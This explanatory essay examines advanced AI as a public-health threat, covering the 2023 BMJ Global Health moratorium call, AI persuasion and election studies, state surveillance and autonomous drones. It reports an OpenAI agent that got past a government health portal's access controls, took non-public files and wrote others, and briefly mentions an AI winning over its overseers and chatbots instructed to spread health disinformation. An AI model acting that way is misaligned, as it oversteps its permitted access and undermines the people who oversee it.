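# Advanced AI as a threat to human health: autonomous weapons, lost work, self-improving AI and the case for a moratorium

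## The doctors' warning of 2023 and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which would otherwise take human thought, from reading an X-ray to drafting a letter. Most medical writing about AI concerns its use in the clinic, including whether it diagnoses correctly, whether it treats patients of different races alike, and who sees their records. A smaller literature treats AI the way public health treats war or tobacco, as something that could sicken or kill whole populations. Its best-known statement is *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which five doctors and public health experts published in BMJ Global Health on 9 May 2023. They argued that the misuse of existing AI threatens health in three ways, and that a more powerful kind, which nobody had yet built,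 could end human existence. They called for a moratorium, or temporary halt, on this more powerful kind until governments had regulated it.

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as reading scans or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and perform the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all of those tasks. Self-improving AI does the research that makes its successors more capable. It is supposed to lead from AGI to superintelligence, as each generation would design a better one and the process would speed up because people no longer set its pace.

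The line between narrow and general AI is less clear than the definitions suggest. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, counts programs that generate text as narrow because, he argues, current systems cannot transfer knowledge between domains and have little or no autonomy. Yet he notes that some people describe GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5, which handle text, images and voice, as steps toward AGI. A program that can draft a contract, write software and discuss a blood test is hardly built for one kind of task. The distinction matters because the moratorium depends on where the line is drawn.

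### The four threats

The first threat is control and manipulation. AI can sort and analyse enormous amounts of personal data, including photographs. *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, gives the authors' examples: elections in Kenya, the United States and France that they believe AI helped to subvert, and governments that use it to watch and oppress their own citizens. The harm to health is indirect, because it comes from the conflict that follows when people stop trusting institutions and one another and become divided.

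The second threat is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Manufacturers could fit them to small drones and produce them cheaply, and the authors feared killing "at an industrial scale". The weapons would kill directly, so the main question is whether anyone will build and use enough of them to kill on that scale.

The doctors also warned about lost work, citing estimates that AI would eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over the coming decade. They granted that much repetitive, dangerous and unpleasant work would be no loss. But unemployed people have worse health on average, automation has so far tended to move income from workers to the owners of capital, and nobody knows how a society would respond if work were unavailable or unnecessary. They also complained that few people were thinking about policies that might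 break the link between unemployment and ill health.

The fourth threat is self-improving AGI. A machine vastly more intelligent than humans and connected to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons could harm or subjugate people, deliberately or not. Unlike the arguments about elections, drones and unemployment, which researchers can study, this one concerns a machine that nobody had in 2023. BMJ Group labelled the article "Analysis; Opinion" and noted that it had been externally peer reviewed. Reviewers can test the logic and references of an analysis, but their approval does not establish that its forecasts are correct.

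### The demand, and how the press reported it

Federspiel and colleagues asked for less than most readers thought. In their abstract, they call for effective regulation, including a ban on certain types and applications of AI, and support calls for a moratorium on the development of self-improving AGI. Other AI research could continue under regulation. But journalists on a deadline work from headlines, and the headline of BMJ Group's press release referred to a halt to AI research and development. BMJ Group opened the release by saying that the researchers had joined "the clamour for a moratorium on AI research", and did not limit the existential threat to certain types and applications of AI until the second paragraph.

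The wider version spread in news coverage. Kennedy, in *Artificial Intelligence May Be 'Threat' to Human Health, Experts Warn*, told health-technology readers that the group wanted research into both AI and AGI halted until it was properly regulated. Axios, in *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023), wrote more loosely of reining AI in. Advisory Board (2023), a firm that advises hospitals, reported that the group thought it "far from clear" that the benefits of AI as a whole outweigh the risks. The Irish Times, in *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023), called the article an open letter, perhaps confusing it with the pause letter that the Future of Life Institute had published weeks before, which explicitly did not call for a pause on AI development in general.

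The difference between halting all AI research and halting only self-improving AGI determines which objections count. That same week, in remarks that Common Dreams ran alongside its report on the doctors, the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected to the pause letter on the grounds that AI promises "tremendous benefits" in medicine and other fields. This is a serious objection to halting all AI research. Armitage, who is not optimistic about AGI, lists systems that beat clinicians at detecting breast cancer on scans and melanoma on skin images, and others that flag diabetic eye disease or draft discharge summaries. All of that work could continue under a moratorium on self-improving AGI. Kurzweil's objection still applies to the narrower moratorium, since a general AI might also find treatments that narrow systems and people would miss, but those benefits are hypothetical and have to be weighed against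 deaths that are also hypothetical.

### Harm in the clinic and harm outside it

Social determinants of health are living and working conditions, such as income, employment, safety and political freedom, that affect how long and how well people live. Public health researchers often call them "upstream", after the story of a doctor who keeps pulling drowning people out of a river and eventually walks upstream to see why they are falling in. Federspiel and colleagues place all three of their narrow-AI threats among these determinants. The threats can harm people who never encounter a medical device, such as a clerk who loses a job or a villager threatened by a drone.

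The pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light is absorbed, makes a good contrast. The Irish Times relayed the experts' example of an "AI-driven" oximeter that read too high in patients with darker skin, so that staff undertreated their lack of oxygen. The "AI-driven" label is doubtful, because ordinary oximeters make the same error, and they use a fixed calibration rather than machine learning. Either way, the harm is clinical, since a false reading leads to a wrong decision at the bedside and an injured patient. Clinicians can check the reading against arterial blood drawn from the same patient at the same moment. A regulator can then make the manufacturer fix the device or withdraw it.

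Harm through the determinants can't be tested this way. Suppose a firm replaces its clerks with software, and one of them drinks more heavily over the following years and dies of liver disease. His death certificate will give liver disease as the cause. To show that losing his job contributed, an epidemiologist has to compare many people who lost work with many similar people who kept it, and rule out the possibility that heavy drinkers were more likely to lose their jobs in the first place. The epidemiologist also has to show that AI caused the job losses. The claim can fail at any of these steps even if the others hold. Medical regulators can recall a harmful product, but they have no similar power over unemployment.

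Some failures of medical AI begin with social determinants of health. Armitage describes a commercial algorithm that predicted which patients needed extra help and affected more than 200 million people in the American health system. Its designers used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because unequal access to care means that less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm substantially undercounted Black patients with complex needs. An auditor could find this error in the data, and better testing would catch others like it. Testing would not address the threats in the 2023 article, however, because they do not depend on faults in medical software.

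### The nuclear precedent

Weapons and labour markets are outside doctors' usual work, and doctors who write about them usually justify doing so on historical grounds. Federspiel wrote the warning with colleagues including Mitchell, who chaired the board of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), and Umaña, who was its co-president. Axios reported it as a warning about a danger akin to nuclear weapons in the 1980s.

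Two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Soviet Yevgeny Chazov, led the founding of IPPNW in 1980. Its members imagined a nuclear warhead exploding over a city and asked what doctors ask after any disaster: how many people have burns, how many surgeons are still alive, and how many beds and how much blood remain. There would be far too many injured people to treat, so they turned to prevention, as medicine does when it cannot treat a condition. Prevention here required changes in arms policy, which meant doctors could speak about a question for defence ministries on medical grounds, without claiming to know more about missiles than generals did.

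Its effect on what governments did is harder to establish. Armitage writes that health professionals played "pivotal roles" in reducing existential risk, and cites the Nobel Peace Prize that IPPNW won in 1985 for its education about the health effects of nuclear war, its advocacy of disarmament and its collaboration across the political divide. The prize is evidence that people listened, but only weak evidence of any effect on arsenals. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, a step that IPPNW favoured, and the timing is at least suggestive. But he also had economic reasons to want a slower arms race, the United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Decades later IPPNW's Australian affiliate helped to launch the campaign behind the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. On this record, the medical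 framing can win attention and shift the position of governments with little to give up, but its effect on nuclear-armed governments remains unproven.

The analogy has a second weakness. By 1980, atomic bombs had been dropped on two cities and doctors had examined the survivors, so IPPNW could take the physics as given and add the medicine. Whether AGI is coming, and whether people could control it, are still in dispute.

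### From a coalition to a single sentence

Armitage, a British general practitioner attached to the University of Nottingham, has done the most to advance the argument. In a version written for fellow general practitioners, he complains that health professionals have paid almost no attention to the threat from AGI. This is a slight overstatement, though little had been written. Besides the 2023 article, *Global health in the age of AI* (Faerron Guzmán, 2024) had cited the existential risks of AI as a reason for the global health community to take part in its development. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) had discussed fears of AI catastrophe on a medical ethics blog, starting from the film *Oppenheimer*.

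Armitage sorts the dangers of AGI into misuse by people and misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He proposes a coalition modelled on IPPNW. Its members would document what automation does to mental health, how far AGI could make biological threats worse, and how AI-driven misinformation changes what people do about their health, as rigorously as IPPNW documented the health effects of nuclear weapons. They would also explain the risks in more familiar terms. Safety researchers talk about alignment and control, which mean little to most ministers, but a doctor could describe the same risk as a number of deaths or a hospital without working records. The coalition would press for regulation that still allows useful applications, but Armitage does not ask for a moratorium.

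In September 2026 Armitage and two others launched Physicians for AI Safety. Deaton (2026), in *Physicians For AI Safety*, reproduces a letter in which Armitage invites a colleague to sign the group's statement, a single sentence saying that the world should treat preventing "severe harm from AI" as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Physicians, residents and medical students in any country may sign. Armitage explains that he and his co-founders kept the statement short so that people could sign without endorsing any forecast or policy. He adds that it does not oppose AI in general; many of the group use AI in their own work.

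The sentence closely follows the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which made the same comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The doctors made one important change, replacing "the risk of extinction" with "severe harm", which a physician who thinks extinction is far-fetched can accept. The newer text therefore covers a broader range of concerns than the demand of 2023, but its request is much weaker. Supporters of a moratorium, of more money for safety research, or of stricter tests of hospital software can all sign a call for priority, so a government can learn very little from the signatures about which of these doctors want.

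Armitage says the purpose is to show that large numbers of physicians see advanced AI as a threat to public health, so the number of signatures is the figure to watch. His letter names one signatory, Ira Helfand, a former co-president of IPPNW. Deaton adds that six prominent physician organisations joined the statement, but does not name them, and presents the group as a reaction to the US health secretary's praise of AI diagnosis on 29 September. Armitage instead links it to an incident that, he writes, the Australian prime minister disclosed on 24 September. According to his letter, an OpenAI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, had got past the access controls of a government portal for health data, taken non-public files and written others to the server. OpenAI noticed only weeks later. Armitage reports no injured patients. The incident is evidence of weak control over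 an AI system within reach of health infrastructure, and it is more relevant to the fourth threat of 2023 than to the first three.

By 2026 the concern had reached the centre of the medical profession. When the IHME (2022), a health statistics institute at the University of Washington, announced a Lancet Commission on the century's threats to health, its summary list included pandemics, climate change, body weight and drug-resistant infections, but not AI. The commissioners presented their findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026, at a session described in the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. They put two threats in the highest of four categories, those that could lead to human extinction by 2100. The Hindustan Times, in *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*, quotes these as nuclear conflict with the famine that would follow,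 and the malicious use of AI, including the development of bioweapons.

The 2023 warning placed the existential danger in AI itself, whereas the commissioners place it mainly in people who use AI to kill. The commissioners also include a system that escapes human control, as Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* shows, but they classify it as malicious use, which is odd because such a system could be dangerous without a malicious user. The Lancet's own editorial called the likelihood of both extinction threats low.

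They also tried to measure the threat. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports their estimate that the world could lose about 10.4 billion years of healthy life to malicious AI by 2100, roughly the same as to obesity or to natural pandemics. The obesity figure draws on data from every country, but the AI figure has no past event of global size to draw on, and the forecasters who worked with the commission diverged widely. The AI figure is a theoretical estimate and is less reliable than the obesity figure, despite their similar size.

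### What doctors can vouch for

Medical training does not teach doctors to predict what software will be able to do in ten years. A sceptic can fairly say that a doctor who warns of superintelligence is lending medical authority to an opinion any well-read layman could hold, and that people will mistake this opinion for expertise because they trust doctors.

Armitage replies that doctors have experience of explaining risk to frightened people and of weighing innovation against safety when the evidence is incomplete, and that they belong to international professional networks. Their role would be to describe the consequences for health and leave alignment and control to AI researchers.

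The reply works for one half of the argument. Every threat in the 2023 article has the form "if AI does this, people will fall ill or die in that way". Doctors and epidemiologists can speak with authority about the second half, such as what long unemployment does to a body or what an engineered infection would do to a city. For the first half they have to rely on other fields. This reliance is modest for lost work, since economists can count jobs. For self-improving AGI, the argument depends almost entirely on the first half, because the harm of extinction needs no medical evidence. The article's most drastic demand therefore concerns the threat on which doctors have the least to add.

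AI forecasters may not have the expertise that doctors lack. Armitage cites surveys in which AI researchers, taken together, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2060 when asked in 2022, and by 2047 when asked a year later. In the 2023 survey, they gave 2116 as the date by which machines had an even chance of being able to do all human labour. That is 69 years after their date for AGI, although a machine that could perform the full range of human intellectual tasks should bring most of that labour within reach fairly soon. Forecasts that change this much with the year and the wording of the question are unreliable, which weakens both the sceptic's suggestion that doctors should defer to the forecasters and the case of any doctor who quotes the forecasts as settled.

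Doctors also have a personal stake in the question of lost work, so they are not neutral on it. Axios quotes Marc Siegel, a professor of medicine at New York University, who asked what would stop insurance companies from replacing him with a cheaper and more predictable machine. This doesn't justify dismissing doctors' claims about unemployment and health, but it is a reason to check them against the studies they rest on.

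## Surveillance and manipulation as threats to health

The doctors argue that AI makes it cheap to profile and persuade people, that this weakens democracy or trust, and that people's health suffers as a result. Each step needs its own evidence, since a very persuasive chatbot might not change the result of an election, and even a stolen election might not affect the death rate.

### Profiles and arguments

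In 2023 most people who worried about political AI were thinking of Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that harvested Facebook data and claimed to fit adverts to each voter's personality. Later revelations suggested that the firm could not do what it claimed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Study suggests we should worry about political microtargeting powered by generative AI*. The idea has some support, since researchers can infer personality traits from what people do online, and tailored messages persuade better in certain situations. But the gain seems small. Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro targeting*, a law firm's summary of one experiment, quotes researchers who found no evidence that targeting people by their attitudes on different issues beat showing everyone a single well-tested advert. Targeting also worked best when it used only one trait.

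*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports newer evidence from four experiments, in which 6,923 online participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

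The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9, and random members of the public by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had done eight hours of paid research on average, and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers then gave them eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they did not significantly improve.

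The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much text it produced and how quickly. Debaters wrote 54 words a message and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much it changed people's views, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. This is only a correlation across 13 groups, but it fits the result of limiting the AI. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong.

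If a campaign can persuade voters by making many claims quickly, whether or not the claims are true, it hardly needs their shopping records. This changes the worry of 2023, which was that campaigns would use personal data to target voters.

### From a paid chat to a vote

The effect fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that talked to voters once in spring would therefore have little effect on their opinions by autumn. In the fourth experiment, on giving to charity, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but a few months later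 neither had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Chatbots can also shift party loyalty, though less easily than opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Short chats shifted candidate preferences much more than political adverts usually do, and about a third of the change remained after a month. The Spokesman-Review reports that chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

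The harder problem for a campaign is getting people to talk to its chatbot. Researchers can pay people to take part in a study, but voters can simply delete a campaign's text. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts had an AI assistant text undecided voters on behalf of one candidate. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied, or about 1%. If the assistant changed the vote of one in ten of those who replied, that would be about 1,000 votes, or one for every 1,100 people texted. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 American midterms by 2.5 voters per thousand, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*, so on this assumption the AI assistant did no better than ordinary texts.

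Reply rates may rise as the software improves. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that imitate the candidate, talk to thousands of voters at once and record what each one wants. Companies that make general chatbots don't need to get voters to reply, because hundreds of millions of people already use their chatbots every week, some to ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could sway an election by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They also mention that an AI with its own goals might win over the people who are supposed to oversee it.

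Evidence suggests that political adverts, by contrast, do little to change voters' minds. Simon and Altay (2025) collected this evidence in *Don't panic yet*, which argues that AI mattered little in the 2024 elections. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another team removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Using AI to produce adverts more cheaply does not make them more convincing.

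By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American election advertising, had counted 220 campaign adverts made at least partly with AI, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). They cost $137 million, against less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, and only 27% carried a disclaimer. Political adverts have rarely changed many votes, but the studies showing this mostly predate convincing fake video. They also provide little evidence about persuasion through conversation, where the measured effects are much larger.

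### The elections the doctors cited

The 2023 article made a stronger claim. Nation.Africa's *Doctors* quotes it as saying that AI "has indeed been used to manipulate political opinion and voter behaviour", with Cambridge Analytica's work in Kenya as an example. The article's examples mostly show that campaigns used AI, which doesn't establish that it changed opinions or votes.

Kenya is the most serious case, because Kenyans have died in election violence. More than 1,000 people died after the December 2007 election and at least 33 around the 2017 election, according to Sur, a human rights journal. Daily Maverick reported that before the 2017 election, parties linked voters' demographic details to their phone numbers and social media profiles. The Nation's *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death* describes targeted adverts full of dangerous ethnic rhetoric, and cites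 a report by the campaign group Privacy International that President Kenyatta's party paid Cambridge Analytica $6 million.

There is good evidence of what the parties were trying to do, but it is much less clear whether it worked. The opposition also had a foreign data firm, which makes it hard to say who gained. The worst violence came in 2007, before Cambridge Analytica existed, and Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 result because of how officials had conducted the election and transmitted the count. Much of the work also involved little AI. Phone numbers can be matched to names with a database, and a hostile website can be put at the top of a search page by buying adverts. Still, the Kenyan case shows that political campaigns could cause harm without changing anyone's vote, because an advert that makes one ethnic group afraid of another could lead to killings whoever wins.

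Experiments on adverts suggest that Cambridge Analytica had a tiny effect, if any, on the American election of 2016. But Donald Trump's victory rested on about 78,000 votes in three states, so even a tiny effect could have changed the result. Nobody can measure a shift that small after the event. The evidence is therefore too weak to justify either calling this "subversion" or flatly denying it.

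The French example looks weakest. The doctors probably meant the emails hacked from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, which appeared online two days before the 2017 run-off and spread partly through automated accounts. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist who analysed the Twitter traffic, found that the people who engaged with the leak were mostly foreigners already interested in the far right. Macron won with 66% of the vote.

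### Democracy and death rates

The next step in the argument is that democracy itself lengthens people's lives. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and stayed that way. To estimate how each country would have fared under continued autocracy, the researchers used a method called synthetic control. They compared the country with a weighted average of 55 countries that remained autocratic, setting the weights so that the average resembled the real country in income, schooling, urbanisation and child mortality.

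Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was 3% higher in the real countries than in their stand-ins. For a 15-year-old with 55 years ahead, that is about 20 months. The link was strongest for causes of death that a government can reduce only by steady work, such as treating high blood pressure or enforcing helmet laws. Within countries, experience of democracy accounted for 22% of the variation in deaths from cardiovascular disease, and income for 12%. Governments also spent more on health as their countries became more democratic. These findings fit the theory that politicians look after voters whose support they need for re-election.

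The main problem is confounding, meaning that a third factor may cause both the democracy and the longer lives. For example, a growing middle class might both overthrow a dictator and smoke less, so life expectancy would rise after the transition but not because of it. Matching countries on income and schooling removes some of this confounding, but Bollyky and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out all of it with observational data. Their finding that the gain began in the first year makes confounding more plausible, because a new government could not build many clinics that quickly. *Democracy Matters for Child Health* notes that most studies link democracy to better health, while a few find little or no effect and point to factors such as national income.

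Elections seemed to matter more than the other parts of democracy. When the team removed free and fair elections from their index, its association with deaths from cardiovascular disease was no longer statistically significant, which did not happen when they removed free expression or the right to vote. This is only a hint that elections matter more, because the p-value without elections was 0.052, just above even the usual, looser cut-off of 0.05.

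Applying the study to AI requires two further assumptions. The first is that health would worsen as quickly when a country moves away from democracy as it improves when a country moves towards it. This might not hold, since all 15 countries were moving towards democracy, and hospitals and seat-belt laws can outlast the governments that introduced them. The second is that AI manipulation would show up in the study's measure of elections, which covers problems such as fraud. A country could still count its votes honestly after a campaign full of fake videos. The findings are therefore more relevant to AI that helps a ruler rig or abolish elections than to AI that helps a candidate win one.

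### Trust and vaccination

Distrust could harm health much faster than bad government, because a parent can refuse a vaccine today. In September 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available to the public, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed false social media posts about the vaccines to 3,000 people in Britain and 3,000 in the United States, and accurate posts to 1,000 in each country. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false posts lowered that intention by about six percentage points relative to the accurate ones. This is a large effect for a few posts, but the researchers measured it immediately afterwards, and what people say they will do about a vaccine that isn't available yet is an imperfect guide to what they will do in a clinic.

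Outside the laboratory, misleading stories that aren't outright false may do more harm than false ones. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in 2024 how stories shared on Facebook had affected Americans' intention to be vaccinated. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but far more people saw unflagged stories that encouraged doubt, such as true reports of a rare death after a vaccination. The researchers estimated that the unflagged stories did 46 times as much harm in total.

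AI's most obvious contribution to health misinformation is to make falsehoods easy to produce. In 2025, Natansh Modi and colleagues gave five leading chatbots hidden instructions to answer health questions wrongly, in a scientific tone and with invented references. Of 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four of the chatbots complied every time and the fifth in 40% of cases. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the exact figures are out of date. False articles do harm only if people read them, and AI helps less with finding readers than with producing text. *Viewpoint on the Intersection Among Health Information, Misinformation, and Generative AI Technologies* (Bandeira, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that false information makes up between 5% and 25% of what people encounter. That range is so wide that an increase caused by AI would be difficult to notice.

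AI content could also damage trust without fooling anybody. In Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the Wesleyan researchers describe a 2026 campaign advert in which a fake Anthony Fauci, the best-known American health official of the pandemic, runs around a state fair with a huge syringe. Few viewers will take it for news footage. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University suggests in The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms* that people may come to doubt everything and dismiss real content as fake. If she is right, they would also dismiss a genuine warning about an outbreak. This is plausible but remains a prediction.

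The same persuasive power can also promote vaccination. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy beliefs as well as into them. The net effect on health depends on who runs the chatbot and what they tell it to argue. So far, the case that AI lowers vaccination is pieced together from separate findings, and nobody has traced an actual fall in vaccination to AI-written text.

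### States that watch their citizens

AI surveillance is a real danger, but the doctors' leading example, China's Social Credit System, was a poor one. BMJ Group described the system as combining facial recognition with data on people's payments, movements, police records and relationships. But Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee, of the Berlin research institute MERICS, reported in 2021 that it was a loose collection of blacklists and databases that dealt mainly with companies and relied heavily on human work. Its best-known penalty, a ban on buying plane and high-speed train tickets, falls largely on people who defy court orders to pay their debts. Chinese police do use facial recognition on a vast scale, most harshly against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but mainly through separate policing systems.

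They also warned that at least 75 other countries were expanding AI surveillance. The number matches a count that Steven Feldstein made for the Carnegie Endowment in 2019, which recorded whether a government used such tools and did not separate lawful policing from abuse. A city that uses cameras to find stolen cars counts the same as one that uses them to find protesters. (Employers watch their staff with similar tools, which is a question about work more than about politics.)

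The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. They found that officials bought more of it after protests, and that the purchases reduced later protest. If surveillance helps autocrats stay in power, and if Bollyky and colleagues are right that democracy improves health, then people in autocracies lose years of life that a transition to democracy would have given them. This argument is better supported than the one about persuading voters, but all the doubts about confounding still apply.

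Much less is known about the health of people under surveillance. Daragh Murray and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who described censoring themselves and avoiding contact with others for fear of surveillance. *Rights experts sound alarm on AI's potential to target activists*, in The Eastleigh Voice, reports that digital rights specialists in Kenya warned a meeting of more than 200 human rights defenders that AI could be used to target and silence them. Isolation and constant fear are bad for people's health, and people who think the police can read clinic records may avoid seeking care. To measure the damage, epidemiologists would have to compare the health of similar districts before and after surveillance cameras were installed, but the governments with the most cameras are among the least likely to release the data.

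## Autonomous weapons and the claim that they could kill on an industrial scale

Software that finds faces in police footage can also find trucks or soldiers in drone video. Federspiel and colleagues feared cheap weapons that would find targets and then attack them.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how they do it. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, weight or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. Some of these weapons use AI, but others are very crude.

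The best-documented recent example is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* retells a New York Times investigation of the attack. Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. In two of them, investigators found a minicomputer of a type that students can buy for $249. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code specifying the targets its developers had trained the drone to attack. As one drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Three of them died, the youngest a 19-year-old student.

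The operators knew where they had sent the drones, roughly when they would arrive and what sort of object the software would look for, but not which object it would pick or who would be standing nearby. Without a radio link, they could not call the drones back. As the ICRC reads the law, a commander must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

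Not everyone would call this full autonomy. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, points out that people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the aim point. The disagreement is about whether the target was the station, which the operators selected, or a particular tank, which the software selected. The drone fits the ICRC's definition because the operators had not designated a specific object. But the definition does not distinguish this drone from one that searched a whole district for vehicles, which would leave far more to the software.

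The definition also covers some old weapons. A landmine is autonomous because the victim sets it off, not the soldier who buried it. The rapid-fire guns that many warships carry against incoming missiles are autonomous too. Radar finds the missile and the gun fires by itself because a person would react too slowly, although a sailor watches and can stop it. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, are also autonomous. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* gives the example of Israel's Harop, which can attack radar equipment by itself. Other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, so they are not autonomous.

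A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous either, even if its pilot sits on another continent. Drones that steer themselves only in the last seconds are harder to classify. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near a Ukrainian border village. Ukrainian crews had lost two ordinary drones to Russian jamming while trying to hit a Russian team in abandoned warehouses. A pilot with the call sign Lipa then flew a model called Bumblebee above the village while his navigator checked its picture against a digital map. Lipa locked the drone onto the east side of one warehouse and flicked a switch. The drone dived, lost its radio link near the ground, kept the building in view and hit the outer wall. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because a person had chosen the building and the software only tracked it.

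*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* shows that governments define these weapons differently. The Dutch definition of 2017 covers only weapons that nobody can stop after launch, which would exclude a ship's gun that a person supervises. Norway's definition, from the same year, excludes highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time. A government with a narrow definition could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons and keep most of the ones it has.

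### Killing without a pilot for each weapon

The claim that autonomous weapons could kill on an industrial scale depends on how many people each weapon needs. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, and often a navigator, for the whole flight, so an army with 1,000 pilots can fly only about 1,000 attacks at once, however many drones it owns. *Tools of war and virtue* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls a process scalable if buying a million times more hardware lets you do a million times more of it. Autonomous weapons would make killing scalable in this sense because no individual has to supervise each one, which would leave money, factories and transport as the remaining limits.

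Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 shows how the need for pilots limits the size of an attack. Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to Russian air bases and reported hitting 41 aircraft, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. If the drones had been autonomous, a larger attack would have needed more trucks but no additional pilots.

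Even partial autonomy makes each pilot more dangerous. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports findings from CSIS, a Washington research institute, on software that steers a small drone through the last stretch of its flight. The software raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one company sells a module for $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 without the module, adding a $75 module and raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the drone cost per hit from about $3,300 to $770. Each pilot also hits five times as many targets per flight. Manufacturing capacity is not much of an obstacle, since Ukraine alone made about two million drones in 2024.

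Before 2023, *Lethal autonomous weapons*, an article in the BMJ, had already warned doctors that such weapons could be produced "rapidly, cheaply, and at scale". *The weaponization of artificial intelligence* (Dresp-Langley, 2023) describes swarms of them as future weapons of mass destruction. But even without pilots, most small drones have a short range, so somebody has to bring them close to their victims. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* argued that defenders can track and shoot down the aircraft that might carry them. Attackers could still use trucks and shipping containers, as Ukraine did, and border checks would catch only some of these.

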